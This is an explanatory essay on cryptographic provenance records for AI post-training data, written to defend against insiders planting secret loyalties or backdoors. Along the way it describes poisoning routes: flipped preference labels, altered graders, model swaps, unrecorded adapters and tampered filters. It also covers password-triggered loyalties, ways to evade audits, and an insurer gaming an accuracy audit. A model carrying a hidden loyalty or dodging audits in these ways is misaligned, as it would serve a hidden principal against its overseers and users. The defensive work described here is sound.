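# Cryptographic commitments and provenance records for AI post-training data

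## What the record is for

A provenance record for post-training data lists every file and other input that entered the later part of a language model's training, where each came from, who approved it and how people changed it along the way. Post-training means all training after general pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Developers use post-training to shape how the model behaves, so someone inside the company who slipped in extra data might also shape the model, in ways nobody else had agreed to. The record is meant to make such an addition hard to hide, and cryptography helps by making the record hard to alter unnoticed. Whether it helps enough depends largely on who controls the record, and the hardest case is when the company's own leaders are the suspects.

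### Post-training, stage by stage

A "base" model, which has only been pre-trained, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through post-training, answered in two sentences.

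Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer collects demonstrations, meaning instructions paired with good responses, and trains the model to imitate them. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that InstructGPT, an early example, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations from human annotators. Modern systems often train on millions, some written by people and some by other models. This is the most direct place for an insider to intervene, because an added demonstration shows the model exactly the behaviour the insider wants, and no reviewer will read millions of demonstrations. The insider could instead tamper with the model that writes the synthetic ones.

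Next come preferences. People, or sometimes another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Many developers then train a reward model on these comparisons, a separate network that gives any answer a score. In the usual form, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers stand for a probability that people prefer A:

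P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula fits the labels as closely as possible. An insider at this stage can change what earns a high score without adding or editing any text, by reversing the labels on comparisons that concern one person or company.

A training run can also use an existing reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an open one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. In that stage, the recipe takes only the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and the reward model generates all the rewards. A list of the run's text files would omit the component that determined which answers were reinforced, so the reward model has to count as an input too.

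In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a reward model or, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, a program that checks whether a mathematical answer matches the expected one or whether software passes its tests. Much of the text used in this stage does not exist until the run is under way. An insider could add prompts, or could change a few lines of the grader so that some behaviour scores slightly higher than it should. Changing the grader would not add a new document to any dataset.

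Real pipelines are less orderly than this sequence suggests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team trained its "Think" models with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and then reinforcement learning with graders. They ran each stage several times with different learning rates and other settings. The final weights of a model made this way come from one branch among many, so anyone who wants to account for them needs their lineage, which is the unbroken chain of recorded steps from a starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to the deployed weights. The team also included instruction data and reasoning traces in a stage before post-training, so a record that began with supervised fine-tuning would miss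 similar material.

Ettinger and colleagues published every stage, checkpoint and data point, which shows that a developer can produce a complete account, at least for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Companies that keep their data secret cannot do the same.

### Secret loyalties and who could install one

Designers of such records worry most about secret loyalties. A model has a secret loyalty if it has been deliberately trained, without disclosure, to advance a particular actor's interests. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that actor the principal, and their examples include an adversary state and an executive at an AI company. According to the summary of the paper in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, these loyalties vary in when they switch on, from a single password to a continuous judgement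 of the situation, and in what the model then does, from one fixed action to whatever it thinks would serve the principal.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, places secret loyalties in a wider threat model. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which degrades a model's performance, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from broad political bias, which repeated questioning can expose, through backdoors that a trigger activates, to loyalties that a model pursues by scheming on its own initiative. They think current models lack the awareness and agency for this last form but may gain them in the near future.

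Banerjee and Aarne's two main routes of attack are poisoning pre-training data and poisoning post-training data. Anyone can try to poison pre-training data by planting text on the public internet, but they cannot control whether it survives filtering. Poisoning post-training data generally takes inside access because the data comes mostly from private sources, although outsiders can, for example, game the "thumbs up" ratings that some companies feed back into training. But an insider can study the company's data filters and write material to pass them, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than data from the open web. They also worry about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one, so that no poisoned data enters the legitimate run.

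The difference between executives and other insiders matters a great deal for a record. An engineer who wants to add an unapproved file has to get round the controls, whereas a senior leader often has authority to override them, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review that follows. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents for what concentrated power without accountability can produce. None of those cases involved AI, but each shows that a company's internal checks can fail at the top. A rule requiring two people to approve each dataset will probably stop a lone engineer, but it does much less against a chief executive who appoints both approvers and tells them that the dataset belongs to a confidential project.

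Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats executives at leading AI projects as the most likely beneficiaries of a secret loyalty and calls for security that is "robust against senior executives". Banerjee and Aarne instead rank nation-states first and rate insiders as moderately likely. The rankings differ partly because they consider different periods. *AI-Enabled Coups* acknowledges that installing a secret loyalty in a prominent system unnoticed would have been very difficult with the AI of 2025, because the technical work would have involved many colleagues. It focuses on a later time, when AI systems do the research and an executive can order them to install the loyalty. The rankings also overlap, since foreign intelligence services recruit employees. Junior researchers remain a risk on either view because they handle the data and weights directly and their actions attract less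 attention than an executive's.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that the end of training is the most promising moment for an attacker to insert a secret loyalty, because one inserted earlier has to survive all the training that follows. But companies keep updating their models after release, so no point is reliably the end, and a record that closes on launch day misses some of the period that matters. The essay also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by accident, partly because there are few plausible principals and auditors can test for each. This depends on companies actually building the monitoring, logging and security, and the author is not confident that they are doing so.

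### Forethought's three plans

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note by Davidson dated 7 January, shows where a provenance record fits among other defences. Under Plan A, an AI company tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way, audits the trained model, and prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for one with different weights or a different prompt. Plan B keeps the audits and the protection against swaps but drops the tracking. Plan C keeps only the audits. Davidson suspected that Plan C described frontier companies at the time of writing.

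Davidson thinks that Plan A gives defenders a strong advantage. Under Plan B, an attacker can pick any password and train the model to misbehave when it appears, using data that the defenders never see. The auditors have only the finished model and must find a behaviour triggered by one input out of an astronomical number. Davidson suggests, for instance, that defenders train ten passwords of their own into the model and then train them out again, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. Under Plan A, the attacker has to poison the model through data that the company has on file. The company can filter that data before training, keep all of it, and search it when an audit finds something odd.

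His proposed experiments reflect this view. In each, a red team tries to poison a model and a blue team tries to detect the poisoning. For Plan A, he would start the red team on the easiest attack he considers, a password that removes the model's safety guardrails, because the setting is hard for an attacker. For Plan B, which he expects to prove insufficient in the end, he would go straight to passwords that trigger a secret loyalty. He does not claim that Plan A would stop every attack. An attacker with access to the half-trained model might craft innocent-looking data that still pushes the weights in the desired direction, or might test data against the company's filter until some gets through.

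This argument is based on the structure of the contest. No experimental results support it yet, and Forethought labels the note as rough research. The argument also depends heavily on the words "all" and "tamper-proof". A company with a gap in its tracking is in the position of Plan B, with the added danger that it believes it is in Plan A.

Black-box audits, which test a model only through its inputs and outputs, already look weaker than Davidson assumed. He wrote that they could probably catch a secret loyalty in the systems of the time, but Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train open-weight models to have proof-of-concept loyalties that evade these audits. A frontier company with better tools and full access to its own weights might still catch such loyalties. But the weaker the audits turn out to be, the more a company needs the tracking.

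Developers have made a little progress since January. In a 19 October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether outputs in live use come from a specific set of model weights, which is directly relevant to swaps. The company also aims to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, with AI systems searching them for signs of misconduct by insiders. Anthropic does not specify in the redacted public version who could alter those records or whether anyone outside the company would hold a copy.

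Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, because capable AI would help build the tracking. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, he expects Plan B instead. He also notes that if research shows defenders can win only with all training data on record, companies may have to start building the tracking well before the danger arrives.

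### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The text "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 value. Suppose a manifest, the machine-readable list of inputs to one training run, includes a preference file's name and hash. An auditor who receives the file a year later can hash it and compare the result with the value in the manifest. If someone has reversed even one label since then, the values will not match. However, a person who can edit both the file and the manifest can replace the old hash with the new one, so the hash has to be stored where that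 person cannot change it.

A commitment is a published value that fixes data now without revealing it. A bare hash fixes the data but may not conceal it. Imagine that a company wants to put on record which of three vendors supplied its demonstrations, and publishes the hash of the vendor's name. A rival can hash all three names and see which one matches. So the company draws a long random number r, joins it to the message m, and publishes

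c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means placing one string after the other. Without r the rival has no way to test a guess, and the commitment is "hiding". To open it, the company reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c. The company cannot switch to another vendor's name at that point, because it would need a second pair of inputs with the same hash; in this sense the commitment is "binding". The same method works for an entire manifest, which lets a company that guards its data fix the list today and show it to an auditor later. The commitment binds the company only to what it chose to put into m.

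A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key vouched for a particular file. For example, the head of a data team might have two linked keys, a private one that she keeps to herself and a public one that she gives to anyone who asks. She signs the manifest with her private key, and an auditor uses the public key to check the signature against the manifest. The check fails if even one line of the manifest has changed since she signed it. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. But the signature is equally valid if she never read the manifest, if she signed on the chief executive's orders, or if the chief executive has a copy of her key.

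### Four claims a record might support

People who say that a company has "verified" its training data may mean any of four things:

1. This data was on the list.
2. The list has not changed since a given date.
3. This data, and nothing else, produced the model.
4. The data is harmless.

Suppose a company trains a model on files A, B, C and D but lists only A, B and C. It hashes the three files, signs the manifest and publishes a commitment to it. A year later, an auditor finds that every hash matches, the signature is valid and the commitment opens correctly. The auditor can be confident that A, B and C were on the list and, if someone outside the company's control has kept the published value, that the list hasn't changed since publication. File D is off-the-record data, meaning data that influenced the model but is missing from the provenance record. Hashing and logging alone support only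 claims 1 and 2. The same is true of more elaborate structures, such as Merkle trees, which combine many hashes into one, and append-only logs, which expose the deletion of earlier entries.

Claim 3 needs evidence about the training run itself, and Banerjee and Aarne explain why this is hard to get. A deployed model's weights stay the same, so the company can hash them periodically and check the result against a reference value. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no stable reference value. Signed checkpoints help establish which versions of the model existed, but not what data changed the weights between one checkpoint and the next. A company could also store the weights, gradients, random seeds and data batch at every step, but this would create a major storage problem. Or it could make training repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun it and check whether it produces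 the same model, but at present two runs on the same data do not generally give identical weights.

Claim 4 is about content, so an unbroken chain of hashes is no evidence for it. Banerjee and Aarne point to a poisoning method called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Inspection may still catch cruder attempts. According to Anthropic's archive page *Previous goals*, the company at first checked a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards against the published principles for its Claude models. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a later re-run again flagged nothing. Those results are mildly reassuring about the pool of data Anthropic sampled, but a file like D would never have been in that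 pool.

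## Deciding what to record

File D in the example above could be a dataset, a reward model, a few changed lines in a grader, or a set of weights that someone added after training. The manifest should therefore include anything that could change the final weights if it were altered, even if nobody at the company thinks of it as data.

### The inventory

The first thing to record is the starting checkpoint. If an insider trained a loyalty into it before the recorded run began, the finished model might still have that loyalty even if every file in the manifest were clean. The entry should contain a hash of the weights, because the same name can refer to different weights at different times. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, a manual for a format that lists the components of software and AI models, includes an example entry for a fine-tuned model. It identifies the parent,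 Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by its name and its address on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with no version hash, so the entry would look the same if someone replaced the files at that address.

The obvious items to record are demonstrations, prompts and preference pairs, and omitting a file of these is the plainest case of off-the-record data. As well as file hashes, the manifest needs the proportions in which files are sampled and the number of passes over each, because training code usually mixes files in chosen proportions and may repeat some of them. If a run reads a 500-record file forty times, the model trains on as many examples from it as from a 20,000-record file read once.

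Preference labels depend on the instructions that annotators receive, so the company should record those instructions. Suppose a manager adds a line telling annotators to prefer answers that treat the chief executive's public statements as reliable, and they follow it in good faith. An auditor without the instructions would find thousands of labels that agree, from people who have never met, and would probably be reassured. The company should also keep each annotator's labels, under a pseudonym, as well as the majority verdict. If a small group reverses labels on one topic, the pattern may be visible only in the individual labels.

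The model specification sets out how the developer wants the model to behave. Annotators may work from it, and it may be in the prompt of a model that writes or grades training examples, so changing one paragraph could affect a large share of the data. The developer should record the exact text in use, including any passages it does not publish. Without that text, an auditor who finds odd examples cannot tell whether they follow the specification.

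For synthetic data, the record should show which model generated each sample. Banerjee and Aarne call this critical, because a model can sometimes pass on hidden traits through text that looks harmless. A product name is too vague, since companies update models without renaming them. A hash of the model's weights is better, and the record should also include the prompt and sampling settings.

A reward model needs both a hash of its weights and its own manifest covering the comparisons it learned from. With only the hash, an auditor could confirm which reward model the run used but would have little help finding out why it gives high scores to answers that flatter one company. The reward model may also have started from another developer's checkpoint. Tracing these sources back eventually leads to a model whose training data the company keeping the records never had, as with the open reward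 model in the *Rufus-Air* recipe, and the manifest should mark that point.

Graders, environments and tools can all change what reinforcement learning rewards, so the entries should cover the grading code, the expected answers, the software tests, the simulated environments in which the model works, and any prompt that instructs another model to act as judge. If the record left out the judge's prompt, an insider could add a sentence to that prompt for one run and remove it afterwards. The company would still have all the answers and scores, but nobody could see why one kind of answer kept scoring well.

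An attacker can also target the data filters. Banerjee and Aarne describe replacing a good filter with a less accurate one, or interfering with a filter while colleagues are still developing it. They suggest planting samples that a working filter should catch, to test whether someone has tampered with it. Those samples need entries in the provenance record too, since a broken filter would let them into training. A filter can also do harm by removing too much. One that deletes every example critical of a particular politician leaves a slanted dataset with no poisoned examples. So the company should record the filter's code, weights and thresholds, and keep what the filter removed.

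But such a detailed entry would help an insider get data past the filters. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making different teams responsible for different filtering stages, though they acknowledge that this slows work and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole pipeline. The company could instead put only a commitment to the filter's details in the manifest.

The record of a training run should also include the training code, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the random seeds and the order of the data. A data loader that adds a sentence to certain records as it reads them would change the training data without changing any file hash. Raising the learning rate while the model trains on one file gives that file more influence. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops a standard for attaching signed histories to media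 files, warns in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that attackers can poison a model by tampering with annotations, how the data is divided up, or its order. The seed lets an auditor check that the recorded shuffling code produces the recorded order, although an insider could still have tried many seeds and kept a convenient one.

Some changes to the weights happen outside any training run. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model frozen. In LoRA, the most popular method, the developer can later fold the adapter into one of the model's weight matrices, W, by calculating

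W′ = W + sBA

where B and A are two small matrices that the training produced and s is a scaling factor. Developers also merge models, for instance by averaging their weights. An insider could train an adapter on a private machine, with data the company never sees, and then add it to the official model. The log of training runs would contain no trace of this. Each merge therefore needs an entry with the hashes of everything that went in, the coefficients, and the hash of the result, and each adapter needs its own manifest. The merge itself is easy to check, because an auditor who has the inputs can redo the arithmetic.

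Developers also choose between candidate models, as the Olmo 3 team did when it ran each stage several times. An insider could train twenty models on approved data and release the one that happens to favour the principal most. This attack is weak because it relies on chance differences between models, but a record can't reveal it without including the rejected candidates and the tests used to compare them.

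### Recording reinforcement learning

A company can list and hash its demonstrations before supervised fine-tuning begins. It can't finish doing this for reinforcement learning data until the run ends, because the model generates much of that data as it trains, and each batch of answers depends on how the previous batch changed the weights. If the model can use tools, the data also includes what they return, such as a web page that may change by the next day.

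The company could keep every output, or only the prompts, seeds, sampling settings, software and weights it would need to generate the outputs again. The second option is not more economical, even though a seed takes up a few bytes and an answer can run to many pages. A hypothetical run, used as an example from here on, shows why.

Suppose a company post-trains a trillion-parameter model on one million records of demonstrations and preferences, averaging 2,000 tokens each. (A token is a word or part of a word, stored as a number.) During reinforcement learning, the model produces ten million outputs, which average 20,000 tokens each because it reasons at length before it answers. Each token takes 4 bytes and each parameter takes 2.

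| Hypothetical item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and preferences | 1 million × 2,000 × 4 bytes | 8 GB |
| Reinforcement-learning outputs | 10 million × 20,000 × 4 bytes | 800 GB |
| One checkpoint | 1 trillion × 2 bytes | 2 TB |
| 1,000 checkpoints | 1,000 × 2 TB | 2 PB |

All the text totals 808 GB, less than half the size of one checkpoint. The figure for 1,000 checkpoints leaves out the optimiser state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter. Adam, a common algorithm, keeps two. At 4 bytes each, they would add 8 TB to every checkpoint and bring the total to 10 PB.

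Now suppose that reinforcement learning consists of 1,000 updates, each using 10,000 outputs. The text for one update takes up 800 MB. To regenerate that text, the company would need the weights that produced it, which take up 2 TB, or 2,500 times as much. It could try to recover those weights by repeating the training up to that update, but it would need the outputs from every earlier update, and it might still get the wrong weights because training is not exactly repeatable. Even a tiny numerical difference can change one token, and the rest of the output may then differ too.

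Storing text therefore costs much less than storing weights. This holds even if the assumptions are some way off. If outputs were ten times as long, the text would take up 8 TB, the size of four checkpoints. The storage problem with the step-by-step record that Banerjee and Aarne consider thus comes from the weights, gradients and optimiser states, and a company can afford to keep everything else.

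For each output, the company should keep the exact tokens, anything the tools returned, the update number, the grader's hash and the score. Ten million scores at 4 bytes each take up only 40 MB. The company should also keep outputs that the pipeline generated and then discarded, because choosing which answers to train on is another way to steer the model. It should keep the seeds and settings too, since they take up almost no space and an auditor may want them for a partial rerun.

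A stored output could still be fake. An insider might write an answer by hand, give it a high score and place it among the model's answers. If the company keeps a checkpoint every fifty updates (twenty checkpoints and 40 TB in this example), an auditor can use a nearby one to estimate how likely the model was to write the suspicious answer. The estimate would be rough, because the nearby checkpoint differs slightly from the model that was running at the time, but it should expose a crude forgery.

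The timing of a checksum matters too. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), which describes a format for documenting datasets, advises against giving a checksum for a file that is still changing. In its example, a publisher that adds each day's stock prices to a single file for the year should wait until the year is over to add the checksum, but one that writes a separate file for each day can add a checksum every evening. A company can do the same with reinforcement learning by closing one file per update and hashing it before the weights change. If it waited until the end of the run to hash the outputs, someone could edit them before then.

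A company that can afford to store the text might still not be allowed to keep it. Some prompts come from conversations with users, who may have a right to have them deleted. The company could delete the text and keep its hash, but an auditor would then know that the text had existed without being able to read it. A record should at least show who made each deletion and why.

### A manifest entry

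An entry for one file in the running example might look like this. The values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "run": "sft-02",
  "file": "demos-017",
  "sha256": "9c41…e07a",
  "records": 40000,
  "passes": 2,
  "generator_weights": "5be0…19d3",
  "generator_prompt": "d210…7f4c",
  "model_spec": "c87f…1d35",
  "unfiltered_file": "73aa…b6f0",
  "unfiltered_records": 52000,
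  "filter": "0e9d…42c8",
  "approved_by": ["dana-r", "li-w"]
}
```

The filter removed 12,000 of the 52,000 records, and an auditor can request them and use the hash of the unfiltered file to check what they were. One model generated the whole file, so a single field is enough to identify it, but in a file with several generators, each record would need its own generator field. Twenty-five filtered files of this size would cover the million records, and the 1,000 updates of reinforcement learning would add 1,000 short entries of another kind. The manifest is tiny compared with the data, and the hard part is ensuring that the training system can read only what the manifest lists.

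### What existing formats capture

A company can use several existing formats to record parts of the inventory, but none covers all of it, mostly because their designers were working on related problems.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) and in-toto cover how software is built. An in-toto attestation is a signed statement that ties a file's hash to some claim about the file. SLSA's build provenance is one such claim, that a particular process made the file from particular inputs. A company could treat a training run as a build whose product is a checkpoint. Version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025), released in November 2025, adds a "Source Track" for threats that arise when people write, review and manage source code. This track suits graders, filters and training code well, since an insider could attack through any of them. But SLSA recommends its provenance formats without requiring them,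 and a company would have to define its own fields for preference labels or reward models. A build also normally starts from inputs that already exist, whereas reinforcement learning generates much of its data during training.

SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for bills of materials, or inventories of components. On 26 January, SPDX (2026) published the first release candidate for version 3.1 for testing, which extends the format from software to whole supply chains. In *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet (2026) reports that the number of relationship types, or labelled links between items, has grown from 59 to 76. The Build profile in SPDX has fields for parameters, the configuration hash, start and end times and environment variables, all of which a training run also has. The Dataset profile covers data collection and preparation.

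CycloneDX has a "pedigree" field for a model's ancestors, which can include fine-tuned versions and adapters. It records much less about training. According to the OWASP CycloneDX guide, which covers version 1.7, a single field describes the learning approach, with five possible values that include "supervised" and "reinforcement-learning". No single value fits a model that went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The model-card part of the format owes much to an early TensorFlow toolkit, according to the guide, and significant improvements are promised. CycloneDX also lets the author of an inventory mark a list of components as "complete". This label is the most interesting part of the format for someone worried about unrecorded data, but it is only the author's own declaration.

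Croissant goes into the most detail about data. Version 1.1, which MLCommons (2026) announced in February, adds provenance that software can read and act on. Its fields can attribute a single label to an annotator, or a whole column of labels to the program that generated them. This covers two of the items companies are most likely to leave out. MLCommons strongly recommends checksums for versioned datasets but leaves them optional, so a company should make them compulsory in its own provenance record. Croissant describes datasets and not training runs, so the company has to record the learning rate, the reward model and the checkpoints elsewhere.

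The C2PA guidance offers the clearest approach to recording lineage. It treats a fine-tuned model as the product of two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning data, and recommends that each intermediate checkpoint record the previous checkpoint and the data in the same way, which gives auditors the unbroken chain they want. C2PA leaves hyperparameters and the security of the training environment to future guidance, and has no guidance yet on how to represent several models working together. It also warns that files in SPDX 2.3, an older version, are unsigned, so an attacker can edit the checksums inside them, and it proposes signing the SPDX file.

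Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, tries to link training data, weights, deployment and each answer the model gives through a chain of signed statements, each containing the hash of the one before. The document is an individual's draft, set to expire on 2 October 2026, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The statement about the data gives a Merkle root for the whole corpus, the number of documents and tokens, and the result of a screening for poisoned data. Sharif also covers quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run, and asks for the size of the rounding errors in each layer, because unusually large ones might be a sign of tampering.

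These formats would be a reasonable starting point for manifest entries, but they have no fields for reward models, graders, seeds or reinforcement-learning outputs. The link between data and weights is also only the signer's claim. Whoever signs the statement about the weights copies in the hash of the statement about the data, and could copy in the same hash after training on something else.

All these formats describe things more fully than decisions. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a log that records both in one sequence. Training software automatically adds technical events, such as starting fine-tuning or saving a checkpoint. People add approvals, waivers of the normal rules, and formal statements on matters such as licensing, each with a named owner and a reason. Every event has the same core fields,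 including the time, actor, model and dataset. Ojewale and colleagues also want the log to cover reward models, preference datasets and the training runs that use them, so its intended scope matches the inventory above more closely than most of the formats do.

The design allows for "profiles", which add rules for a particular setting. A high-risk profile might require an approval before any deployment. A company could write a post-training profile that requires two approvals for every manifest entry before a run begins. If an executive then ordered an exception, the log should contain a waiver with a name and a reason. But the log would not record the exception if the executive told someone to leave it off.

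That would be easy in the prototype, an open-source Python library. A developer adds it to a training script with a couple of lines, and the script also runs without them. The library records settings such as the learning rate, batch size and seed. It can also register datasets, but hashing their contents is optional. Its built-in training events don't cover graders or batches of reinforcement-learning outputs, though developers can define their own events. Ojewale and colleagues present the library as a demonstration that such logging is feasible. They leave to future research how auditors would use the logs and whether having them changes what companies do.

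To protect the log, the library gives each event a hash of its contents and the previous event's hash. If someone changes an old event, the hashes no longer match from that point on. But a person who can write to the file can recalculate all the later hashes, or delete the most recent events, and the remaining chain will pass the check. Ojewale and colleagues mention a stronger option, anchoring the log to a timestamping or transparency service outside the company.

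## Hashing the data and logging the hashes

Ojewale and colleagues suggest anchoring a log outside the company. To do this, the company must compute a short value from all the data and put it somewhere outside its control before anyone has a reason to alter anything. To produce this value, it writes each record in a fixed byte format, adds a random salt, hashes the result and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. It then publishes the root of the tree and appends it to a log that outsiders check. Carelessness in any of these steps can let an insider cheat.

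### Preparing the records

The manifest entry in the running example contains one hash for a file of 40,000 records. To check a single record against it, an auditor needs the whole file of about 320 MB, but the company may be willing to show only a few records. Hashing every record separately solves this problem, but only if everyone agrees on exactly which bytes make up a record.

The same record can be written as different sequences of bytes. In JSON, the format of the manifest entry above, the label can come before or after the prompt, with or without spaces between them, and Unicode has two ways to encode "é". A harmless program that loads and resaves a file may change these details, and then the hashes no longer match. After a few thousand such false alarms, an auditor might well dismiss a real alteration. So the company needs a canonical format, which allows only one way to write each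 record.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype ledger for training data, designed for data marketplaces. The ledger writes JSON keys in a fixed order and rounds model weights to eight decimal places before hashing them, so that tiny numerical differences don't change the hash. Rounding also gives many slightly different sets of weights the same hash, so a company that wants to identify a particular checkpoint should hash the exact bytes of the stored file.

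For text, it is probably best to hash the sequence of tokens that the model will read, because the code that turns text into tokens could alter the text. In the running example, each token is a 4-byte number. A record could consist of a format version, the record type, the length of each field and then the tokens. The lengths are needed to mark where each field ends. For example, a preference record contains a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer. If nothing marked where the better answer ends, an insider could move its last sentence to the start of the worse one without changing the bytes or the hash.

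The company also needs to add a salt, a random number that plays the same part as r in the commitment to a vendor's name. Training records can be as easy to guess as a name on a shortlist. Suppose that annotators label comparisons from a public dataset. Everyone can look up the prompts and the answers, so the only secret in each record is which answer the annotator preferred. A rival who obtains an unsalted hash therefore has only two versions to test. Recovering a million labels takes two million hashes, which a laptop can compute in seconds. With a salt, the hash of record i becomes

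c_i = H(0x00 ‖ r_i ‖ m_i)

where m_i is the record in canonical form, r_i is 32 random bytes, and 0x00 is a single byte that marks the value as belonging to a record.

Every record needs its own salt. If a whole file shared one, the company would have to reveal it to open the first record, and the auditor could then test guesses about all the others. A million salts take up 32 MB. The company could instead calculate each salt from one secret key and the record's number, and store only the key. But if it stores a random salt for each record, it can delete a user's conversation by destroying both the record and its salt, and nobody can then use the remaining hash to test a guess about what the user wrote. With either method, an executive could frustrate an audit by deliberately losing the salts or the key, because the company can't open a commitment without its salt.

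### The tree and the inclusion proof

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. The version that most suits a provenance record comes from Certificate Transparency, a system for publicly logging the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define each node above the bottom row as

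H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

where "left" and "right" are the two hashes beneath it. When there are n records, the left half of the tree takes the first k of them, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n, and the same rule applies within each half. Seven records therefore split into four and three:

```
                 root
               /      \
             k          l
           /   \       / \
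          g     h     i   j
         / \   / \   / \  |
        a   b c   d e   f |
        |   | |   | |   | |
record  0   1 2   3 4   5 6
```

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish records from nodes. Without them, someone could present the 64 bytes of g and h as a record and get a valid proof for it, because those bytes hash to k.

Suppose that an auditor asks to see record 3. The company hands over the record, its salt and three hashes: c, g and l. The auditor then works up the tree:

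d = H(0x00 ‖ r_3 ‖ m_3)

h = H(0x01 ‖ c ‖ d)

k = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ h)

root = H(0x01 ‖ k ‖ l)

If the last value equals the published root, record 3 was in the tree when the company published the root. To pass off a different record, the company would need two different inputs with the same hash somewhere on the way up. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. One of them, c, is the hash of the neighbouring record 2, which is another reason to salt every record, including those the company never expects to open.

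The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A tree with p levels holds up to 2^p records, so a tree of n records needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes per proof, where the brackets mean rounding up. The running example has one million records of demonstrations and preferences, which is between 2¹⁹ (524,288) and 2²⁰ (1,048,576), so a proof takes at most 20 hashes. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, which makes the proof at most 640 bytes. The last 16,960 records need fewer hashes because the tree is slightly lopsided. If the company instead published one hash of all the record hashes joined together, it would have to send the auditor all million record hashes, or 32 MB, to prove the same thing. A tree of the ten million reinforcement-learning outputs would need at most 24 hashes per proof, or 768 bytes.

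The way a developer builds the tree can affect whether the root reveals duplicated records. When a row has an odd number of hashes, Xu and colleagues duplicate the last one to make a pair. A list of three records therefore has the same root as that list with its third record repeated. In the running example, halving a million six times gives 15,625, which is odd, so the last 64 records could each appear twice in the training file without changing the root. An insider could use this to double the influence of those records. The rule that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling use avoids this problem if the company publishes the number of records along with the root, because that number determines the shape of the tree.

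Two other choices in the prototype would be unsafe here. Xu and colleagues salt the commitment to the model's weights but not the hashes of the documents. They also build the ledger's root for the dataset from document IDs. Unless each ID depends on the document's contents, someone could replace the text behind an ID without changing the root.

An inclusion proof can only show that a record is present. To show an auditor that a particular document is absent from the training data, the company has to either open every record or build a second tree in sorted order and show the two adjacent records that the document would have fallen between.

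### Committing before training and before the audit

The company has to publish the root before training starts. Otherwise it could wait for the result before deciding whether to list file D. In reinforcement learning, each update's file of outputs needs its own root. If the 1,000 updates in the running example took twenty days, the company would need a new root about every 29 minutes.

The company also has to commit before it learns what the auditor will check. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can go wrong when a company doesn't. The paper examines schemes that let a company prove something about a secret model, such as its accuracy or fairness. These schemes combine commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In many of them, the company could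 know the test questions before it committed to a model.

The main example is an insurer that wants to deny claims but must pass an accuracy audit. The insurer adds the audit cases to its training data with their correct labels, then surrounds each one with almost identical cases labelled "deny". It trains a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, in the ordinary way. The tree learns to answer the audit cases correctly and to deny nearly everything else. The insurer can prove that it trained the model correctly and that the model passed the audit, because all the cheating happened in the choice of data.

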